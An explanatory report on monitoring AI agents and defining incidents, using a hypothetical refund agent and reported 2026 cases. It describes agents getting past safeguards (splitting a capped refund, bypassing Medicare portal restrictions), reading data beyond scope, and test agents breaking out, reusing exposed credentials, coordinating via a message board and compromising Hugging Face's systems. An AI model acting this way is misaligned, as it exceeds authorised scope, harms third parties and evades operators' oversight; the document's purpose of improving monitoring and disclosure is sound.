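# How firms can monitor their own AI agents and track incidents

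## Who runs an AI agent and who can see what it does

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, edit a file or send a payment, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests from an agent to other software). Nearly half came from software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for a few percent at most. In those smaller areas, agents handle customers' records and money, often with little human attention, so a firm that uses them there needs a way to find out what they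 did.

It is hard to say how many firms run AI agents, because most official statistics cover AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Firms with agents are a subset of these, so at most about a fifth of businesses run agents, provided that respondents know what their software contains. They may not, because some agents arrive inside purchased software, many of them switched on by default, according to David Baum in TechTarget's interview *The AI agent governance gap*. Baum runs Roval, which sells tools for governing agents, so he has an interest in the problem looking large. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* counted agents separately and found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses.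 Its fieldwork dates from February to May 2025, according to Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that carried it out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from a mid-2025 McKinsey survey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but it warns that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The 62% also includes organisations that were only experimenting and may not have handed a whole business process to an agent.

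### A refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer receives about 100,000 refund complaints a month. An agent with four tools handles each complaint in a separate run, which is one execution of the agent on one task from start to finish. The retailer built the agent in customer-service software rented from another company, and the agent's model runs on the servers of the company that trained it.

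| Tool | What it does | What the permissions allow | What the retailer has authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Returns the items, price, delivery status, buyer's name and earlier refunds | Any order from the past two years | The order of the customer who complained |
| Pay refund | Sends money back to the card or account that paid for the order | Any order number, up to $200 per payment | One refund per order, to the customer who complained, for no more than the price paid |
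| Send reply | Emails the customer who complained | Any text | A correct account of the decision |
| Pass to staff | Puts the case in a queue for a person | Any case | Every claim above $200, every suspicion of fraud, and anything the refund policy does not cover |

No person approves refunds of $200 or less. The last column shows the agent's authorised scope, which is narrower than its permissions. The payment software receives only an order number and an amount, so it can enforce a cap but cannot restrict refunds to the customer who complained. It would also allow a $300 claim to be split into two payments of $150, which would break the retailer's rules.

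The mechanics of a run matter for everything that follows, because they determine who holds which piece of it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for programmers, the model never executes anything itself. It puts out a structured request, other software carries the request out, and the result goes back into the conversation. For the refund agent, an ordinary run looks like this:

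1. A customer writes that her order, number 48213, arrived broken. The customer-service platform sends the model her complaint, the retailer's standing instructions (including the refund policy) and a description of the four tools.
2. The model returns a request to look up order 48213.
3. The retailer's code queries the order database and returns the record: one kettle, $64, delivered on Tuesday, no earlier refunds.
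4. The platform sends the model the whole conversation again with the record added. The model returns a second request, to refund $64 on order 48213.
5. The retailer's payment code checks the amount against the cap, instructs the card processor and returns a confirmation.
6. The platform passes the confirmation on, the model requests a reply to the customer, and the platform sends the email. The model's next response contains no tool request, which ends the run.

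A trace is the ordered record of these steps, including the inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. At 100,000 runs a month, spending two minutes reading each trace would take the retailer about 3,300 hours a month, the work of about twenty full-time staff.

### What each party sees

Four parties have a stake in the run. The developer trains the model. The platform vendor sells the software in which firms build, host or embed agents. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent in its own operations. The affected outsiders are the customers and anyone else who receives a payment or fails to receive one. One company can fill more than one role, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code. For the refund agent, the roles are separate, and each party can see roughly the following.

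| | Developer | Platform vendor | Deployer (the retailer) | Affected outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model internals and reasoning | Yes | At most a summary of the reasoning | At most a summary, unless it hosts an open model itself | No |
| Prompts | Yes, request by request, within its privacy terms | Yes | Its own instructions and the complaint; perhaps not text that the platform adds | Their own complaint |
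| Tool calls | The request and the returned result, but not the code that ran | Those that pass through the platform | Those that reach its systems; the rest only if the platform supplies a trace | No |
| Business records | Only what a tool result contains | Only what the retailer stores there or sends through | Yes | Their own order and bank statement |
| Final harm | No | Rarely | Sometimes, after a complaint or a check of the accounts | Yes, often without knowing that an agent was involved |

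No column in the table is complete. The developer's looks the strongest in the top rows because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers understand the technical architecture and can read the intermediate reasoning that a model produces on the way to an action. Developers see less of what the lower rows cover. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. Each request includes the conversation up to that point, so Anthropic receives overlapping snapshots with no marker of where a run began or ended. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place, or whether a person reviewed an action afterwards. It had to estimate human involvement by having Claude classify the tool calls, and Claude classified 73% as having a person in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats estimates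 of this kind as upper bounds, because manual checks found cases where Claude had identified a person who was not there.

The retailer, by contrast, owns the order database and the payment ledger but mostly can't see the reasoning behind a refund. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the documentation for customers who build on its models, explains that they can request a summary of the reasoning but cannot see the raw version, although they pay for it as output. A firm that hosts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, has better access to the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the handling of raw reasoning for such a model and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer it.

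The platform sits between the developer and the retailer. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product of the vendor and the business customer, neither of whom can fully see the other's part. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, where the customer fills in fields in a ready-made prompt template and the platform selects the model automatically. Of the 30 agents in their index, 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified customers who hit a usage limit. For many of the business products, they could not establish whether customers can inspect individual runs. They worked from public documents up to the end of 2025, so paying customers may well be able to see more.

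The same split occurs in other industries. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients, where the data about each run is spread across several actors who do not share it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that those who serve agents to users and those who provide the tools should both keep activity logs, so that investigators could reconstruct events afterwards. (The paper uses "deployer" for the company that serves the agent to users, which in the retailer's case is closer to the platform vendor.) For the refund agent, only the retailer could compare a trace with the ledger and the order database, but it needs the vendor to hand over the trace.

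### The release cycle

Developers test, publish and replace models in a release cycle that they schedule themselves. In pre-deployment tests, the developer runs a new model on set tasks to measure what it can do and how it responds to attempts at misuse. The developer describes the tests and the safeguards in a system card, a public document that usually appears with the model. At launch, customers get access to the model and platform vendors add it to their products. The developer then releases updates, such as a new version of the model or a changed safety filter. Finally, the developer retires an old version by switching it off, and every agent still running on it has to move to another.

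A system card for the refund agent's underlying model cannot cover the retailer's refund policy or order database, because neither was part of the tests. Few agents have system cards of their own. Staufer and colleagues found them for only four of the 30 agents they studied (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use).

The retailer also does not choose when the cycle reaches it. In the TechTarget interview, Baum describes an upgrade that raises a model's confidence just past a limit that the old version stayed under, so the agent makes a decision nobody intended. The refund agent might then pay claims directly on doubtful photographs of damage that the old version passed to staff. Finding the cause requires knowing that the model changed and when.

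Behaviour can also shift between launches. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. At the 99.9th percentile, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping at each model launch. Anthropic's suggested explanations include users coming to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks, and improvements to the product around the model. This is one coding product measured at an extreme, and the figure fell back somewhat after mid-January. Still, it suggests that checking an agent only when a new model comes out is not enough. The retailer's own circumstances also change independently of the developer's launches, for example with returns after Christmas, a rewritten refund policy or a change of card processor.

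### Healthy software, wrong payment

Monitoring after deployment means measuring a system while it is in use, continuously or at intervals. Firms have long done this with ordinary software, usually by tracking uptime (the share of time a service is available), the number of errors and the response time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls this operational monitoring and separates it from functionality monitoring, which covers whether a system still works as intended.

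The refund agent shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that the customer with the broken kettle mistypes her order number as 48231, which is another customer's order for an $89 blender, delivered the same week. Her message says only that the order arrived broken, so the only mismatch with the record is the buyer's name, and this time the name does not affect the model's output. The model requests an $89 refund, which is under the cap. The card processor confirms it, the other customer receives the money, and the customer with the kettle gets an email saying that her refund is on its way.

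The retailer's dashboard shows this run as a success because the service was up, each tool call returned a success code, and the run took only a few seconds. The access logs don't reveal the problem either, because the agent looked up the order through an account that was authorized to do so. In an older refund form, a programmer would have written a rule that the buyer must be the person asking, and the form would have stopped any transaction that broke it. With the agent, that judgement depends on how the model processes a text, and a wrong judgement has the same format as a right one.

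To monitor an agent's behaviour, a firm has to compare the content of a run with something outside it. A simple check for this error is to match the sender of the complaint against the buyer on the order. Other checks could count the refunds on each order or compare the refund amount with the price paid. All of them need the retailer's own records, which neither the developer nor the platform vendor holds in full.

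The retailer should build the check into the payment code, which would make this particular mistake impossible, but it should still monitor the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints work for failures that somebody predicted, and monitoring is there for the others. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before the company caught it. At the retailer, the agent might next approve a refund based on a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, or a new model version might apply a sentence in the refund policy more generously than the old one did. In either case, the buyer and the amount would both match, even though the retailer should not have paid the refund.

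## What counts as an incident

The $89 refund for somebody else's blender is clearly an incident. The retailer had forbidden such payments, nobody expected this one, and it cost money. Other events have only one of these features, and sensible employees can disagree about whether to record them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told a security conference in 2026 that there is no shared definition inside firms either, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

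### Unexpected, unauthorised, harmful, reportable

An event involving an AI agent can be unexpected, unauthorised, harmful or reportable. It is unexpected, in the everyday sense, if the people responsible did not foresee it. It is unauthorised if it falls outside what the firm has decided the agent may do. It is harmful if it leaves someone worse off, including the firm itself, and reportable if a law or contract obliges the firm to tell an outsider about it. With an agent that handles refunds, for example, an event can be any one of these without being the other three, though people often use the words interchangeably.

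| Only this holds | What the agent does | Why the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | Answers a Portuguese complaint in Portuguese, which nobody had thought about | The retailer allows any correct reply, and this one is correct |
| Unauthorised | Opens a customer's other orders to see how often she complains | Staff noticed the habit during the trial and left it alone, and she still gets the right refund |
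| Harmful | Refuses a claim made 34 days after delivery, because the policy allows 30. The customer was in hospital and loses $64 | The retailer knew that its deadline would produce such refusals and wanted the agent to apply it |
| Reportable | Pays 3,000 correct refunds in a day after a product recall, when the card processor's contract requires notice above 1,000 | The retailer planned the payments, and the customers were owed the money |

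In the last example, the duty to report exists only because a contract imposes it. The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to report an event unless it involves serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

For its own records, the retailer should merge the first two notions and define an unexpected action as any action outside the authorised scope, or one inside it that the responsible people did not foresee and would have wanted to know about. Opening a customer's other orders is outside the scope, so it counts even though the staff have got used to it. Otherwise breaches would go unrecorded once people came to expect them. The condition about wanting to know excludes trivial novelties, such as a new greeting in the emails. The Portuguese replies still count if nobody on the team can read them.

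### Four published definitions

Two of the best-known definitions come from bodies that collect incidents, and two come from laws. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the terms of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains what editors admit to the database, a public archive of press reports, court filings and similar documents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" and compares it with the other definitions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, a Californian law on the most powerful AI models.

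| Source and term | What it covers | Is harm required? | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event in which developing, using or malfunctioning AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes, of any size. Financial loss counts as harm to property | Excluded. They fall under a separate term, "AI hazard" |
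| AI Incident Database, "AI incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | No, but the event must go beyond ordinary inconvenience | Included, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | A malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Excluded |
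| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception | Excluded, except for deception |

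A retailer that used either legal definition as its internal threshold would record almost no incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if every run of the refund agent wrongly paid out the $200 maximum, the losses would take more than four years to reach $1 billion. The law's reporting duty also applies to the companies that train the largest models, so it would not apply to the retailer.

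The AI Act's threshold is lower, but its reporting duty is still narrow. According to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), the duty under Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, while a separate one covers the most capable general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the main high-risk areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and gives December 2027 as the earliest date for their obligations. Refunds for kettles probably fall outside all of these areas. Much more serious events may also fall outside the duty to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones.

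These thresholds make sense for an authority that wants to hear only about grave cases, but a firm that used them internally would miss the small events that come before a grave one. Perset and Aranda point out that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and the retailer could not notice this happening if it had discarded the small ones.

The AI Incident Database comes closer to what a firm needs, but it usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped as designed. In the guide's example, it counts as near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. That rule is reasonable for a public archive but wrong for a firm. If the refund agent requests a $400 payment and the cap blocks it, the retailer should want to know, because the agent attempted something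 outside its scope and the next attempt may be one that no cap covers. For a firm, a near miss should be any event that could have caused harm but didn't, whether because of a safeguard, a person or luck.

The OECD's definition would cover the blender refund because it sets no minimum loss. Its weakness is that firms often find out about harm late. The customer with the broken kettle may wait two weeks for her money before she writes again, and the customer who received $89 for nothing may never write. The retailer can detect a breach of the authorised scope as soon as the run ends, if it has written the scope down.

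### Writing the authorised scope

Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He calls it the delegated-autonomy boundary, the point where an agent exceeds the authority it was given. He worries that firms will buy more and more dashboards while their agents' limits remain a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour.

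A scope is checkable if someone who was not there can tell from a record whether the agent broke each rule. "Handle refunds responsibly" fails this test. The retailer could write the following for the refund agent.

| Subject | Rule | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent uses only the four listed tools and looks up the order before it pays | Tool calls in the trace |
| Data | It opens only the order in the complaint, and only if the sender is the buyer. Anyone else, such as the recipient of a gift, goes to staff | Trace and customer accounts |
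| Amounts | It pays one refund per order, for no more than the price paid. Claims above $200 go to staff whole | Payment ledger and order database |
| Destinations | Money goes only to the buyer who complained, and email only to the address that sent the complaint | Ledger and mail log |
| After a refusal | If a tool rejects a request, the agent passes the case to staff. It may not change the amount, order number or tool to get the same result. After a time-out, it first checks whether the request went through, and may repeat it once, unchanged, if it did not | Order of steps in the trace |

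Some instructions can't be fully checked this way. The retailer also wants each email to describe the decision correctly, and no database field records whether it does. Narrower checks can cover part of this instruction, such as whether the email states the same amount as the ledger and whether the policy clause it cites exists. A reader has to judge the rest, and the scope should specify who that reader is.

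The document also has to change with the agent. Arora warns that an agent's powers can grow as it gains tools, without anyone reassessing whether they still suit the original task. Suppose the retailer adds a fifth tool, which issues store vouchers. The $200 cap on refunds no longer limits what the agent can give away, even though each action looks normal. A simple safeguard is to require a rule in the scope for each tool before anyone connects it.

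Arora's point holds for breaches of a rule, but not for all monitoring. If a new model version starts to accept doubtful photographs of damage, the agent may stay within every rule in the table while the share of claims it pays climbs from, say, 70% to 80%. A monitor can detect that rise without a written boundary by comparing this month with the last. But someone must still decide whether 80% is acceptable, and that decision amounts to a new rule.

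### Hard cases

A customer claims $300 for a broken coffee machine. The payment tool rejects the request because it exceeds the cap, so the agent submits two payments of $150. The customer may well be owed the full $300, but splitting the claim is still an unexpected action because the agent bypassed a control meant to leave the decision to a person. Commenting on an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare website, Arora said that a monitor should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is denied and then tries another route. But a monitor that flagged every retry would be useless, because ordinary software routinely retries after network faults. The rule in the table therefore separates rejections from time-outs, and the retailer's tools need to return a different message for each.

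Permitted actions can turn out badly too. A customer drops her kettle, photographs the pieces and claims it arrived broken. The agent pays her $64, as a careful employee would have done. Any refund policy attracts some false claims, and the retailer accepted a certain loss when it wrote its own, so a single payment like this is a cost of doing business. If false claims rise well above the accepted level, the rise is unexpected and someone should investigate. A security team that looks only for intruders would miss it because, as Porter put it, "there may be no attacker here", only a system that creates risk while doing what it is authorised to do.

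In the reverse case, the agent reaches a correct result by taking a forbidden step. To judge whether a complaint is plausible, it opens twelve other customers' orders for the same kettle, finds several reports of breakage and pays the refund. The refund is correct and the customer is satisfied, so a definition based on financial loss would miss this incident. But the agent has read the records of twelve people unconnected to the claim, and only the trace shows it. The retailer should record this and then decide how to respond. If the check proves useful, the retailer could build a tool that returns the number of complaints about a product without any names, and add it to the agent's permitted scope.

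An agent can also cause harm through a person's actions. Suppose the agent's email tells the customer to boil the damaged kettle once more to see whether it leaks, and she scalds her hand. The run contains only a successful order look-up and a successful reply, and the injury happens in her kitchen a day later. The published definitions still cover harm that involves a human step. In its account of the Commission's draft guidance, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis, which counts as indirect causation. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system, and a firm can apply this test to the kettle. If the customer ignores the email, the database's editors would usually treat the bad advice as a product error, but the retailer should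 record a near miss because the next customer may follow it.

#### One fault in 500 runs

The retailer adds an unclear sentence about "faulty appliances" to its refund policy, and over the next week the agent refunds 500 kettles that had simply worn out, at about $64 each. Is this one incident or 500? Sidhu and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems.

The AI Incident Database partly addresses when to group related events. Its editors can classify a later event as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, with substantially similar causes and harms. They may keep a single record for a coordinated campaign, and under the database's guide they should not create another for every transaction unless that record would be useful by itself. The OECD's definition also allows a series of events to be one incident.

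A firm can make it a rule to open one incident for each cause and attach every affected run to it, along with the number of runs, the total loss and the dates of the first and last runs. The kettle errors are then one incident with 500 occurrences and a loss of about $32,000. The retailer needs to report both incidents and occurrences. If it reported only incidents, this fault would look no bigger than the single blender refund, and if it reported only occurrences, one bad sentence could obscure everything else that happened that month. If the same fault returns after being declared fixed, the retailer should open a new incident, because the repair has failed.

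The cause is often unknown on the first day. Until someone finds it, the retailer can group runs that broke the same rule with the same tool under the same model version, and split or merge the groups later. It should grade severity by the group's total loss, because 500 small losses graded separately will each look too small to matter.

### A working definition and a severity scale

Put together, these choices give the retailer a definition that it could use:

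An agent's unexpected action, or its failure to do its work, counts as an incident if it harmed anyone, either directly or through a person who relied on the agent's output. It also counts if it could have caused such harm but a safeguard, a person or luck prevented it. It also counts if the agent got round a refusal or used other customers' data outside the authorised scope.

The refusal of the hospital patient's claim is not an incident under this definition, because the agent did what the retailer intended. The case belongs in a review of the refund policy.

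Scales for grading severity already exist for public cases. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to score the harm in each case from the AI Incident Database across ten categories. A retailer can manage with fewer categories, but it needs thresholds for money and the number of customers affected. It should also consider whether it can undo the harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes this factor in its framework for incident reports. The figures below are illustrative, and a bank or a hospital would choose others.

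| Level | What qualifies | Refund-agent example | Who looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not an incident) | An unexpected action with no harm and no plausible route to any | Replies in Portuguese | Software counts them, and a person reads the totals |
| 1 | A near miss, or a reversible loss of up to $500 | The $89 blender refund; the $400 request that the cap blocked | A reviewer reads a sample |
| 2 | A loss of $500 to $10,000, use of other customers' data outside the scope, or any attempt to get round a refusal | The $300 claim split in two | A reviewer reads each one |
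| 3 | A loss above $10,000, more than 100 customers affected, or harm that nobody can undo | The 500 worn-out kettles | A manager decides whether to stop the agent |
| 4 | An injury, or an event that the law may oblige the firm to report | The scalded hand | Senior management and lawyers |

An event that meets the criteria for several levels takes the highest one. A near miss is rated one level below the harm it would have caused, but never below level 1. An email with the dangerous kettle advice is therefore level 3 even if nobody follows the advice.

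One objection to such a broad definition is that it will flood the people who review incidents. If 1% of the agent's 100,000 monthly runs contained an unexpected action and each took ten minutes to examine, the reviews would take about 167 hours a month, or one full-time job. At 5%, the work would need five people, and tired reviewers approve runs without checking them properly. The AI Incident Database had a similar problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the database's launch, submissions that did not meet its definition of an incident had piled up in the review queue. The database now has a second, looser category for such submissions, the "issue".

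Levels 0 and 1 likewise let the retailer record far more than anyone reads. That answers most of the objection, but events still have to be sorted correctly. Software can sort by amount or by number of customers, but it is much less able to tell whether the responsible people would have wanted to know about an unfamiliar action. An event that it wrongly puts in level 0 may go unread. The retailer should have someone read a small random sample of level 0 every month, and move the threshold if the samples repeatedly include events that belonged at a higher level.

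## Whether firms can rely on developers to track incidents

A definition and a severity scale are only useful if somebody applies them to the runs. The retailer might hope to leave most of that work to the developer, which employs specialists, can read the model's reasoning and already publishes safety reports. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. A developer's tests cover a model, but refunds are paid by a combination of that model with the retailer's prompts, tools and permissions.
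2. The combination changes on dates unrelated to the developer's releases.
3. Developers disclose incidents late and leave out details that customers need.
4. The retailer stays largely responsible for what its agent does.

If all four premises are true, a retailer that relied on its developer would have to answer for events that nobody had tested for, and it might hear about them months later or never. Developers could make the premise about disclosure false by reporting every incident the same day, but the other three would still be true because they follow from how firms build and buy agents.

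### What a developer's test covers

A developer with thousands of customers cannot test every configuration of every customer's agent. The retailer's refund agent, for example, has two versions of the refund policy, one for Christmas and one for the rest of the year. The retailer can also switch each of the agent's four tools on or off and choose among three model versions. That makes 96 configurations of one small agent, not counting changes to the prompt.

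Developers sometimes test a different combination of model and safeguards from the one they sell. In its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI explains that the models under test lacked the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review of its deployed products. It had removed safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Such a test may overstate the danger of a well-guarded agent, and it does not show what happens when a customer connects an agent to a payment tool with loose permissions.

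Still, the retailer can learn a good deal from developers' findings. The test behind the attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning. This suggests that an agent needs a permitted way to stop working on a case it cannot solve. The refund agent has a tool for passing such cases to staff, but the retailer can learn only from its own runs how often the agent uses that tool when it should.

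An adviser to companies divides the work in much the same way in an opinion piece for Observer. The adviser says buyers should demand independent test results relevant to their intended use, and must also check the permissions, data access and system connections in their own deployments. The piece contains no data on how often developers' tests miss something, but buyers would need their own checks regardless, because a test cannot include a tool that the retailer adds afterwards.

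### Changes between releases

Each request to a hosted model includes the name of the model that should answer it. A pinned version is an exact name, often including a date, that refers to one trained model until the developer retires it. A moving alias is a more general name, such as that of a model family, which the developer can redirect to a newer version. If the retailer uses an alias, the refund agent may run on one version on Monday and another on Tuesday without anyone at the retailer changing anything.

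An alias gives the retailer improvements without any work. Pinning a version lets the retailer test the new one first and choose when to switch, but only until the pinned version is retired. Customers of a platform that selects the model for them, such as HubSpot's Breeze, can't pin a version.

The refund agent might go through the following changes in five months, only one of which coincides with a developer's announcement.

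| Date | Change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | The platform moves its customers to a cheaper model | Platform vendor |
| October 12 | The agent gets a fifth tool, which issues store vouchers | Retailer |
| November 20 | The refund cap rises from $200 to $300 for the Christmas season | Retailer |
| January 15 | The pinned version stops working and the agent moves to its successor | Developer |

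Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The share of its coding answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The code itself may have been no worse, and a person would ignore the marks, but a program that ran the answer unedited would have failed. A firm that had pinned the March version could have found this problem before switching.

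Pinning a model version doesn't protect a firm from faults in the developer's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to that model. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which they occurred. A customer checking only for version changes would not have detected the problems either, because the model's name and version stayed the same.

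Both cases involve models that have since been replaced, and neither involved an agent paying out money. But they show that a hosted model's responses can change while the customer's own code stays the same. The retailer knows when it changes a tool or a cap and can check the agent after each change. It may not know when a vendor swaps a model or a server develops a fault, so it also needs scheduled checks and a statistical test to distinguish real changes from chance variation.

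### Late and partial disclosure

The broadest figures on disclosure come from Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI agents. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold's ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents as of October 30 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The incidents happened between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in 12%.

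The refund agent completes about 230,000 runs in 70 days. The missing versions also mean that if the retailer reads that another company's agent has been getting round spending limits, it cannot tell whether its own agent runs on the same model.

Manifold has an interest in these numbers looking bad, since firms that distrust developers' disclosures are more likely to buy monitoring. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered another Manifold report, which criticised existing tools for scanning the components of agents. IT Brew does not explain how Manifold searched for incidents or decided that a company had fully disclosed a root cause. The ledger also leaves out incidents that companies never noticed or never made public, and including those would probably lengthen the median. The 70 days are counted from the first action, so they include both the time a company took to notice an incident and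 the time it took to tell anyone. The ledger is therefore good evidence that disclosure rarely comes within days, but much weaker evidence that developers knowingly hold incidents back.

#### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published dated accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, so readers can distinguish when a company noticed the attack from when it told others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared first. OpenAI followed with a statement, a longer summary and the technical report, which also covers events from before the attack.

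| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | In a training run, an agent uses an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file |
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some internet access that the rules did not allow |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes the compromised software offline. Cyber tests resume on July 7 |
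| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes the technical report |

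OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents as the likely cause, and it told the public a day later. That is fast compared with Manifold's median, but counting from the first sightings in late May, it took about eight weeks. Secrecy does not seem to explain most of that delay. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know the significance of the message board, although a team had seen it in use in May and responders had come across it again in June. A rule requiring companies to report an incident within days of recognising it would not have helped much here, because most of the delay came before OpenAI recognised the incident.

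Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and, without waiting for OpenAI, used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days. Its 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, was out by July 29, according to Fortune (2026), four weeks before OpenAI's own. However, Hugging Face could not establish from its own records whose model had attacked it.

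#### Later disclosures

OpenAI's account of the damage kept growing. In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised or misaligned activity, as Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) and other outlets reported in early October. The two figures measure different things, because a notice need not mean a breach. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI also sends one when it cannot establish whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. The review was continuing, and OpenAI expected to notify more organisations.

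In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the authorities heard about it in September, TechSpot reports. Anthropic's incidents took a similar time to become public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to July 30 and the earliest of the tests to April. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places Anthropic's discovery after OpenAI's announcement. Meta then reported a break-out by one of its models, which Risky Bulletin traces to the same test at an outside security company. If Anthropic began looking because a competitor had found something, its customers learned of the incidents partly by luck.

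In at least one case, outsiders disclosed an incident before the developer did. On September 4, researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the incident public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI may not have had a clear duty to disclose it. The EU code of practice that it signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI wrote it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

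Outside audits may be incomplete too. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI let its independent auditors see data from only one week of the operation. The allegation is second-hand and comes from a politician who was pressing the company for answers.

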